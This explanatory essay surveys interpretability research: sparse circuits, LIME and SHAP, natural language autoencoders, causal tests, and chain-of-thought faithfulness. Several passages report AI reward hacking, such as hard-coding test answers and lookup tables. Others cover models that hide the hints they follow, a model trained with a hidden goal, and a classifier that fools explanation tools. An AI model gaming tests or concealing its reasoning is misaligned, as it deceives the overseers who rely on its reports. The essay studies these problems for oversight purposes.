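In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the wiring simpler. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task on its own. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text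 equally well overall.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, and a person can state what each step means.

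Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It contains a number that represents how deeply the list is nested, and "nesting depth" would be a reasonable label. But the wiring shows that the model computes this number by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average. When they made nested lists longer, the model did start to close them with one bracket instead of two, a failure that nobody could have predicted from the label alone. Longer lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

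These results come from easy tasks. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. In more complex tasks, some parts still had mixed roles. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

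A part can also have one meaning within a circuit and others elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for a description of each weight that holds across all the text a model normally reads. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%.

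In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled reliably passed, compared with only 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. A fairer comparison is between two models with the same design, where 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no adequate description. Some of them may have effects too small to measure. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

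### Useful interventions without a complete list

Researchers who defend this work reply that even a partial decomposition can be useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that partial insights can rule out explanations of a failure and guide the design of a fix. Its examples include methods that use sparse autoencoders to edit what a model has learned, and a project that extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives older examples, such as a 2013 study whose analysis of image classifiers led to a better classifier.

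In a small demonstration, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and a way to translate activations between the two. They found the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and changed it from double to single. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, its probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. They didn't need to know what the rest of either model was doing.

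The defenders are right about interventions, because an engineer can judge an edit by its results. It is less clear that looking inside the model is the best way to get those results. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods that use the models' internals. In August 2025, Potts thought the field still had no clear success in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's parts played a role.

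### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Safety claims are often claims that a model lacks something, and an incomplete list of the model's parts is a much bigger problem for these claims. An overseer of the coding agent that hard-codes its answers might want to know whether the model has a part that stands for "expected value in a test". If she finds one, its label is right, and changing it changes the code, she has her answer without having to understand the rest of the model. If she finds none, the part may still exist but be mislabeled or missing from her list, or the concept may be spread across several parts whose labels look innocent.

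How much a fruitless search should reassure her depends on how often the search finds parts that do exist. Suppose she starts out thinking the part is as likely to exist as not. Her search finds an existing part with probability *r* and never reports one that doesn't exist. If she finds nothing, the probability that the part exists is (1 − *r*) ÷ (2 − *r*). With the 9% recovery rate from the artificial data, this probability is 48%, so she has learned almost nothing. With a 43% recovery rate, it is 36%. She needs a method that finds about 95% of existing parts to get it below 5%. Nobody knows the recovery rate for a real language model, and it is probably lower than average for rare concepts.

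Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify claims such as "the model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list everything the model uses.

Deleting an identified part does not avoid the problem. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may represent refusal in other ways too. Removing that direction would therefore not prove that the model can no longer refuse.

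A weight of zero supports a very limited claim of absence, namely that one part has no direct influence on another. In a sparse model, a researcher could in principle trace every connection a part has. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could trace them without knowing the task in advance. They expect this to be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose six main components have 283 such connections.

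## Post-hoc explanation: accounts given after the output

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output or a model produced after the fact, by another method or by the model itself. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, contrast it with intrinsic explanation, where developers constrain the model so that its own structure serves as the explanation, as in a decision tree. Post-hoc methods need no such constraint, so people can apply them to models whose parts nobody can label. The main kinds are:

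- Heat maps, which colour each pixel or word by its influence on the output. A common method calculates how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly.
- Local approximations, such as LIME and SHAP, which imitate a complex model near one input with a simple formula.
- Similar examples, which are past cases that the model treats much like the present one.
- Stated reasons, which a language model writes when someone asks why it gave an answer.
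- Descriptions of activations, in which a second language model reads the first one's activations and puts them into words.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It never looks inside the model. To explain one output, it takes five steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person would recognize, such as words or patches of an image.
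2. Create many variants of the input by removing pieces at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its score.
4. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the score from which pieces are present. The weights are the explanation.

Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, and the whole review is "not bad". There are only four variants:

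| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 |
| not | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| (nothing) | 0.5 |

If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 0.275, adds 0.25 for "not" and adds 0.05 for "bad". The word "bad" actually lowers the score by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.5 after "not", but a reader of the formula would conclude that it makes the review slightly more positive. A weighted sum cannot represent one word reversing the effect of another. The formula gives the original review 0.575, well below the model's 0.8.

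SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score. "Not" changes the score by −0.2 when it comes first and +0.7 when it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The share of "bad" is again 0.05. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's score and its baseline, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but they still don't show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

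LIME and SHAP also test the model on artificial inputs that it would rarely receive in use. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2020) exploited this with a classifier that discriminated by race on real records but applied a harmless rule when it detected artificial ones. The explanations then tended to show the harmless rule. A developer could use the same technique to hide how a model treats real cases.

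### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility from mechanistic faithfulness (which they called "faithfulness"), two properties that researchers had often confused. They argued against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. People can't see the computation, so they can only judge whether the explanation resembles their own reasoning. If a model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, people would rate a heat map that highlights the dog above one that highlights the snow, even though the second map is the accurate one.

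People's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc too, as Lipton noted. We accept a surgeon's account of her decision without inspecting her brain, but a hospital can compare it with her notes, her colleagues' recollections and her other operations. A model's account needs the same kind of outside check.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A heat map that depends on the learned weights should then change. The simplest maps did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random. They still traced the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at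 all. The same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel concluded from a theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the decision.

Later work made the check look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results came from the choice of tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily pass, and that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the pattern of activity below them intact, so even a good map need not change completely. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a heat map is accurate, though failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

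### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the input?

A description of activations is potentially more useful than a heat map because it could include what the model has inferred but not written. But activations also contain much of the input, so a second model could recover the text from them and answer from its own general knowledge. Its description might then be accurate but useless to the overseer, who already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion.

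In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for privileged information with questions such as which currency a country uses. In one method, LIT, researchers train the second model to answer questions about activations. In another, Patchscopes, they insert an activation into a model that has not been trained for this. Li and colleagues compared the methods with a model that saw only the input text.

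| What the second model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after training (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, no training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text on average. The researchers then trained a program to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which also averaged 0.64.

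In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the first model, but not the second, on the countries, favourite foods and other details of invented people. Both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse test, only the second model was trained on these details, so a true description of the first model's activations should have contained none of them. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of this, but the second model was clearly supplying answers that were not in the first. Some tests of newer methods, including those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), therefore use questions whose answers are not in the input text. Li and colleagues used small models, and most of their tasks were questions with short answers.

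The most ambitious of these methods is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the original activations.

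Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on their standard tests, but their case studies are better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached "vodka", the first plausible clue, so the researchers could not have learned this from the text up to that point. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

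They also audited a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. The model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so the study's name may have come from the verbalizer's own training instead of the activations. This difference may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment.

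### Identifying an activation without describing it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is rewarded for producing text from which an activation can be rebuilt, whether or not the text is true. The text can identify the activation without describing it, as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and an experiment in a forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, supports it. Developers normally start an NLA's training with sensible summaries of the input, but the experiment used deliberately false statements instead, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting NLA captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the input were false.

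Few of the normal NLA's claims were true either. During the part of training that rewards reconstruction, the share that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. The post calls claims "plausible" if they are true of the text, whether or not readers would find them convincing. Both NLAs usually quoted the last fragment of the input correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of its claims about specific details were.

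*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the same gap by using an NLA's reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor ranked the account of the right activation above accounts from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same account with one claim made false, it ranked the true version higher only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test covered one NLA and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about the model's plans or beliefs would be harder to judge.

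Interventions can test a description without relying on how convincing it sounds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA described Opus 4.6 as planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

In another set of experiments, they counted how often descriptions suggested that the model thought someone was testing it. The count was higher in safety tests than in ordinary use, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. They concluded that NLAs can detect a suspicion the model does not voice. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would produce the same pattern. This seems right. The experiments show that the descriptions track something real about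 the situation, but "the model believes it is in a test" is one interpretation among several.

Researchers are trying to make the descriptions more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training reward and slowed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by other means, but found that prolonged training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but overseers should follow the research paper's advice to read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur.

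### What explanations do to their readers

An explanation helps someone judge advice only if it makes them better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. If it makes them accept more of both, they may feel better informed without making better decisions. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, notes that people who do not know how uncertain a prediction is may rely on it too much or too little.

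Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people who classified reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate with explanations than with only the system's answer and its confidence.

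Explanations do not always have this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. People checked the advice when doing so was worth the effort. A highlighted path through a maze is quick to verify, but a persuasive paragraph about a legal argument may take as long to verify as the argument itself.

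Coding agents now supply written explanations with their work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, the safety organization SaferAI and elsewhere, examines how an AI company might review code that its own agents write. It uses a method from safety engineering that looks for accidents in which no single part fails. In the study's model of the process, a human reviewer receives the code with the agent's explanation. The explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to find, so the reviewer checks the code against the agent's stated intention instead of judging it independently. The researchers expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

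The agent that hard-coded its prime numbers shows the risk. A reviewer who reads its report first may run the tests, see them pass and approve the code, while one who starts with the code sees two special cases and a zero. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A company could measure it by planting errors in some code and varying whether reviewers see the explanation first, last or not at all.

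### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, and the people in those cases receive a false account. She also disputed the belief that understandable models are less accurate. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts used.

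Madsen and colleagues answer that many companies cannot follow this advice because they lack the expertise to design such models, so they buy general-purpose ones instead. They add that a model's built-in explanation is often only partial. Some older language models, for instance, assigned a visible weight to each of their intermediate results, and researchers read these weights as the importance of each word. But the network had already combined information from different words before it assigned the weights. For such models, the claim of a built-in explanation needs as much testing as a heat map does.

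Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, question the boundary between ante-hoc interpretability and post-hoc explanation. Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with thousands of nodes. The tree is transparent, but no applicant could understand all of it. A program can follow one refused application to its end point, look at a neighbouring end point and report that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been below $5,000. The program produced this explanation after the decision, but the explanation is guaranteed to be true of the tree because it comes directly from the tree's structure. It is incomplete, since it covers only one applicant and one change.

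Sokol and Vogt therefore judge an explanation by its source rather than by when it is produced. An explanation drawn from the model's own structure can be reliable in a way that one drawn from a separate imitation, such as LIME's formula, cannot. This weakens Rudin's division into two kinds, but most of her advice still holds because the program still needs a transparent tree to read. Her alternative is practical for loans and bail but not yet available for large language models, partly because sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues require a lot of computation.

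### Explanations as leads and as grounds for complaint

An account can help researchers decide what to investigate even if it does not describe the mechanism. Madsen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where researchers use heat maps over genetic sequences to choose which regions to study. The map may be wrong about the biology and even about the model, but a laboratory experiment will settle the biological question. The NLA's references to Russian were similarly useful because the researchers could search the training data.

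Explanations can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. Standard fairness tests compare groups named in advance, such as men and women. Madsen and colleagues describe employers whose hiring software rejected applicants for a clerk's job because they had not mentioned floor-buffing. Standard tests would miss this error because people without floor-buffing experience are not a protected group. An explanation that highlighted the missing phrase would have made the error obvious, and the employers could then have counted how many applicants it affected.

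A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision, even if neither she nor the employer knows how the model works. If a heat map highlights "women's chess club" on her CV, she can ask the employer to remove the phrase and run the software again. If her score rises, she has evidence that the phrase counted against her. If it stays the same, that complaint fails, though the model may still infer her sex from something else.

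## Mechanistic faithfulness: whether an account matches the computation

Mechanistic faithfulness is the match between an account of a model and the computation that produced the model's output. It is separate from how plausible the account sounds. The same account can be true of one network and false of another that gives the same answers, and it can become false when a developer trains the network further. Anyone who claims faithfulness therefore has to specify which account, model and inputs they mean.

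### Same answers, different steps

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in different ways. One keeps a running total, adding 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. The other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. Both return the same answer for every whole number *n* (5,050 when *n* is 100), so nobody could tell them apart by comparing answers.

The two programs do differ if someone changes an intermediate value. After the running-total program has added 50 numbers, its total is 1,275. Adding 10 at that moment changes the final answer to 5,060. The other program's only intermediate value is 100 × 101 = 10,100, and adding 10 to that changes the final answer to 5,055. An account of a program's steps implies what will happen when someone changes one of them, and researchers test accounts of neural networks by checking such predictions.

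Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the two kinds of match separate names. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations over a stated range of inputs. They base this definition on the view that the structures a trained network has learned already contain an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. On this view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

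A complete list of the network's calculations would match the computation perfectly but be too detailed to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that compress the computation into something a person can understand, and they accept that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a far more precise one.

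They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations with four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the neural network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include tools, search procedures or several models.
- Ontic: it refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions that help someone predict it.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces how each step brings about the next, without gaps, instead of reporting a correlation or a purpose.
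- Falsifiable: an experiment could show that it is wrong.

Under this definition, reading a chain of thought is not mechanistic interpretability, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as an explanation of the system. They acknowledge that humans might be unable to understand a faithful explanation if the network relies on concepts that nobody can translate into familiar ones. Mechanistic interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant. They conjecture that they are, and leave it to others to prove or refute this.

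### Probing, removing and patching

Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben gave a melon to" and continues with "Anna". A researcher thinks that one component of the network records which name appears twice, and that the model uses this record to choose the other name. She can test her account in three ways, each stronger than the last.

The weakest test is to train a probe to read the repeated name from the component's activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the information is there, but the model may never use it. A powerful probe may also compute the repeated name itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to create a rich catalogue of the information in models' activations, but they caution that conclusions from its presence must be drawn carefully. *Causality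 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the similar point that correlations may reflect a confounding factor. For instance, if the repeated name is always the second one in the researcher's sentences, her probe may be picking out the second name rather than the repeated one.

Removing the component gives stronger evidence. The researcher sets its activations to zero, or to their average, and checks whether the model still picks the right name. If the model now fails, the component matters, but not necessarily for the reason she gave. Removing a car's battery stops the headlights from working, but the battery doesn't control when they turn on. If the model still succeeds, the component may still matter, because another component may do the same job when this one is missing.

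Patching tests what the component contributes. The researcher changes the second sentence to "Anna gave a melon to", so that the right answer becomes "Ben". She runs the model on this altered text but replaces the component's activations with those from the original text. If the component records the repeated name, the model's prediction should shift back towards "Anna".

She can measure how far it moves. Let the margin be the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben". The restoration is then

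R = (patched margin − altered margin) ÷ (clean margin − altered margin)

Suppose the margin is 2.0 on the original (clean) text, −1.0 on the altered text and 0.5 after the patch. Then R = (0.5 + 1.0) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference between the two runs. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means it restored the original margin. R can also fall below 0 or above 1. It is useless when the clean and altered margins are almost equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

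R = 0.5 does not mean that a component does half the work. Suppose two components both record the repeated name and do equal work. Patching either one alone may give R = 1 if the model needs only one of them, or R = 0 if it needs both. A researcher who patches only one component at a time can therefore be badly misled.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from earlier work by Harding to decide whether activations represent a property. The criteria correspond closely to these tests. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank partly because it could show "full" when the tank is empty.

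An account that passes all three tests can still be wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that a mechanism may not extend beyond the prompts on which researchers tested it. A pathway may also be sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary, because the model has other ways to produce it.

### How many accounts can pass the same test?

Causal tests can identify the true account of a network only if no other account passes them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR with identical results. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks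 whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two common ways of looking for an explanation, and most of the explanations they found contradicted one another. The first way is to find a circuit for the task and then work out which logical operation each of its neurons performs. This yielded 85 circuits that never made a mistake, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as its steps would. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

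As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because this left fewer spare neurons.

The circuit test is fairly lenient because it deletes everything outside the circuit, which shows that the circuit could do the task alone, not that the intact network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which researchers would have to justify leaving out each excluded part. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They also consider no longer requiring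 a single correct explanation. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and predict the same results, and an explanation that lets people predict or control a model may be good enough. The experiments used toy networks, and large language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

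Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with the second approach. That approach is based on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a protection against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can translate between their states so that interventions on both have matching effects. Researchers usually train the translation, called an alignment map, and then patch activations through it. They score the match by how often the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

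The theory does not limit how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and without such a limit, one can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to represent the algorithm's steps.

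Their experiments used sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complex alignment map, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights, so the models passed the test even though they could not perform the task. A sufficiently complex map can supply the algorithm itself, so a perfect match doesn't show that the network computes it.

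Restricting the map makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match with a 410-million-parameter model became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability at the task. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction means nothing without an assumption about how networks encode information, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. They add that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. Finding it may require complete knowledge of the network, and researchers with limited data might never manage it.

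Causal tests are still useful despite these two results. Failing them is evidence against an account, and passing them means more if the map is simple and the same procedure fails on an untrained network. An overseer also doesn't always need a unique account. If several explanations of the coding agent pass every causal test, and in all of them the model copies the expected values from the test file, she can conclude that it copied them without deciding which explanation is right.

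### Hints that models follow and do not mention

A chain of thought is the model's own account of its reasoning, and it is rarely specific enough to compare with activations layer by layer. Researchers therefore often test it without examining activations, by introducing something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) and described by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice exam questions and examined the answers that the hints influenced. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded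 correct answers raised the acknowledgment rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. A case counted as influenced if the model changed its answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used two automated methods to check whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table leaves out the sixth type of hint, which moved the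 suggested answer to the top of the list and added no text that a model could mention.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
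| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. As judged by Sonnet, it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and quoting it as a fixed property of the model would be misleading.

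Whether a reader sees the hint mentioned also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or the final answer. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the answers.

These experiments give convincing evidence that an account is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. The two runs differed only in the hint, and the answer changed to match it, so the account omits something that affected the answer. Mentioning the hint is much weaker evidence that an account is faithful.

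### Mentioning a cause and following it as stated

Suppose a model answers B to a physics question, but changes to C when a professor recommends C. Its chain of thought says, "The professor suggests C, but I'll work it out for myself", and then presents a calculation with an error that leads to C. The text mentions the advice that caused the change but misdescribes its role, so a reader would think the model had set the advice aside. This may be why the word search and Sonnet disagreed so much about the professor. The word search accepted phrases such as "the professor believes", while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. But Sonnet also had only the text, so it could not tell whether the model had followed the reasoning it wrote.

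Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that does not depend on particular hints. They picture information flowing from the prompt *P* through the chain of thought *C* to the answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer passes through the chain of thought. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions:

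- Sufficiency: someone who reads the chain of thought has little uncertainty left about the answer. In symbols, *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- Completeness: someone who has read the chain of thought would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

A chain of thought can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. For example, a model may write out a correct proof after it has effectively settled on its answer. Anyone could derive the answer from the proof, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Researchers can establish necessity only by intervening on the chain of thought, just as with the components of a network.

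Jia and colleagues measure these properties partly by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text, then comparing the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the chain of thought's. They checked their measures on two models. Language-model judges had found that one acknowledged influential hints 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order, but a measure of how much the answer shifts when the model cannot see its chain of thought ranked them in the opposite order. The agreement is weak evidence for the sensitivity measures, because a measure would rank two models correctly half the time by chance.

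The training experiments by Jia and colleagues are more informative. They gave a small model arithmetic problems along with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, and rewarded correct answers. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. When they changed the training so that only the text of the chain of thought contributed directly to the weight updates, the model mentioned the guess much more often.

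They then tested whether these mentions affected the answer. They changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought, and compared how far each change shifted the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger influence. With the modified training, the chain of thought had about as much influence as the prompt or more, so the model had not simply learned to add a remark about the professor.

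In another experiment, the models repaired faulty programs and earned their reward by passing visible tests. They learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, like the agent that hard-coded its prime numbers. With ordinary training, their chains of thought almost never contained the table and often described a genuine search for the bug. With the modified training, the trick was visible in the chain of thought far more often, but the models still used it.

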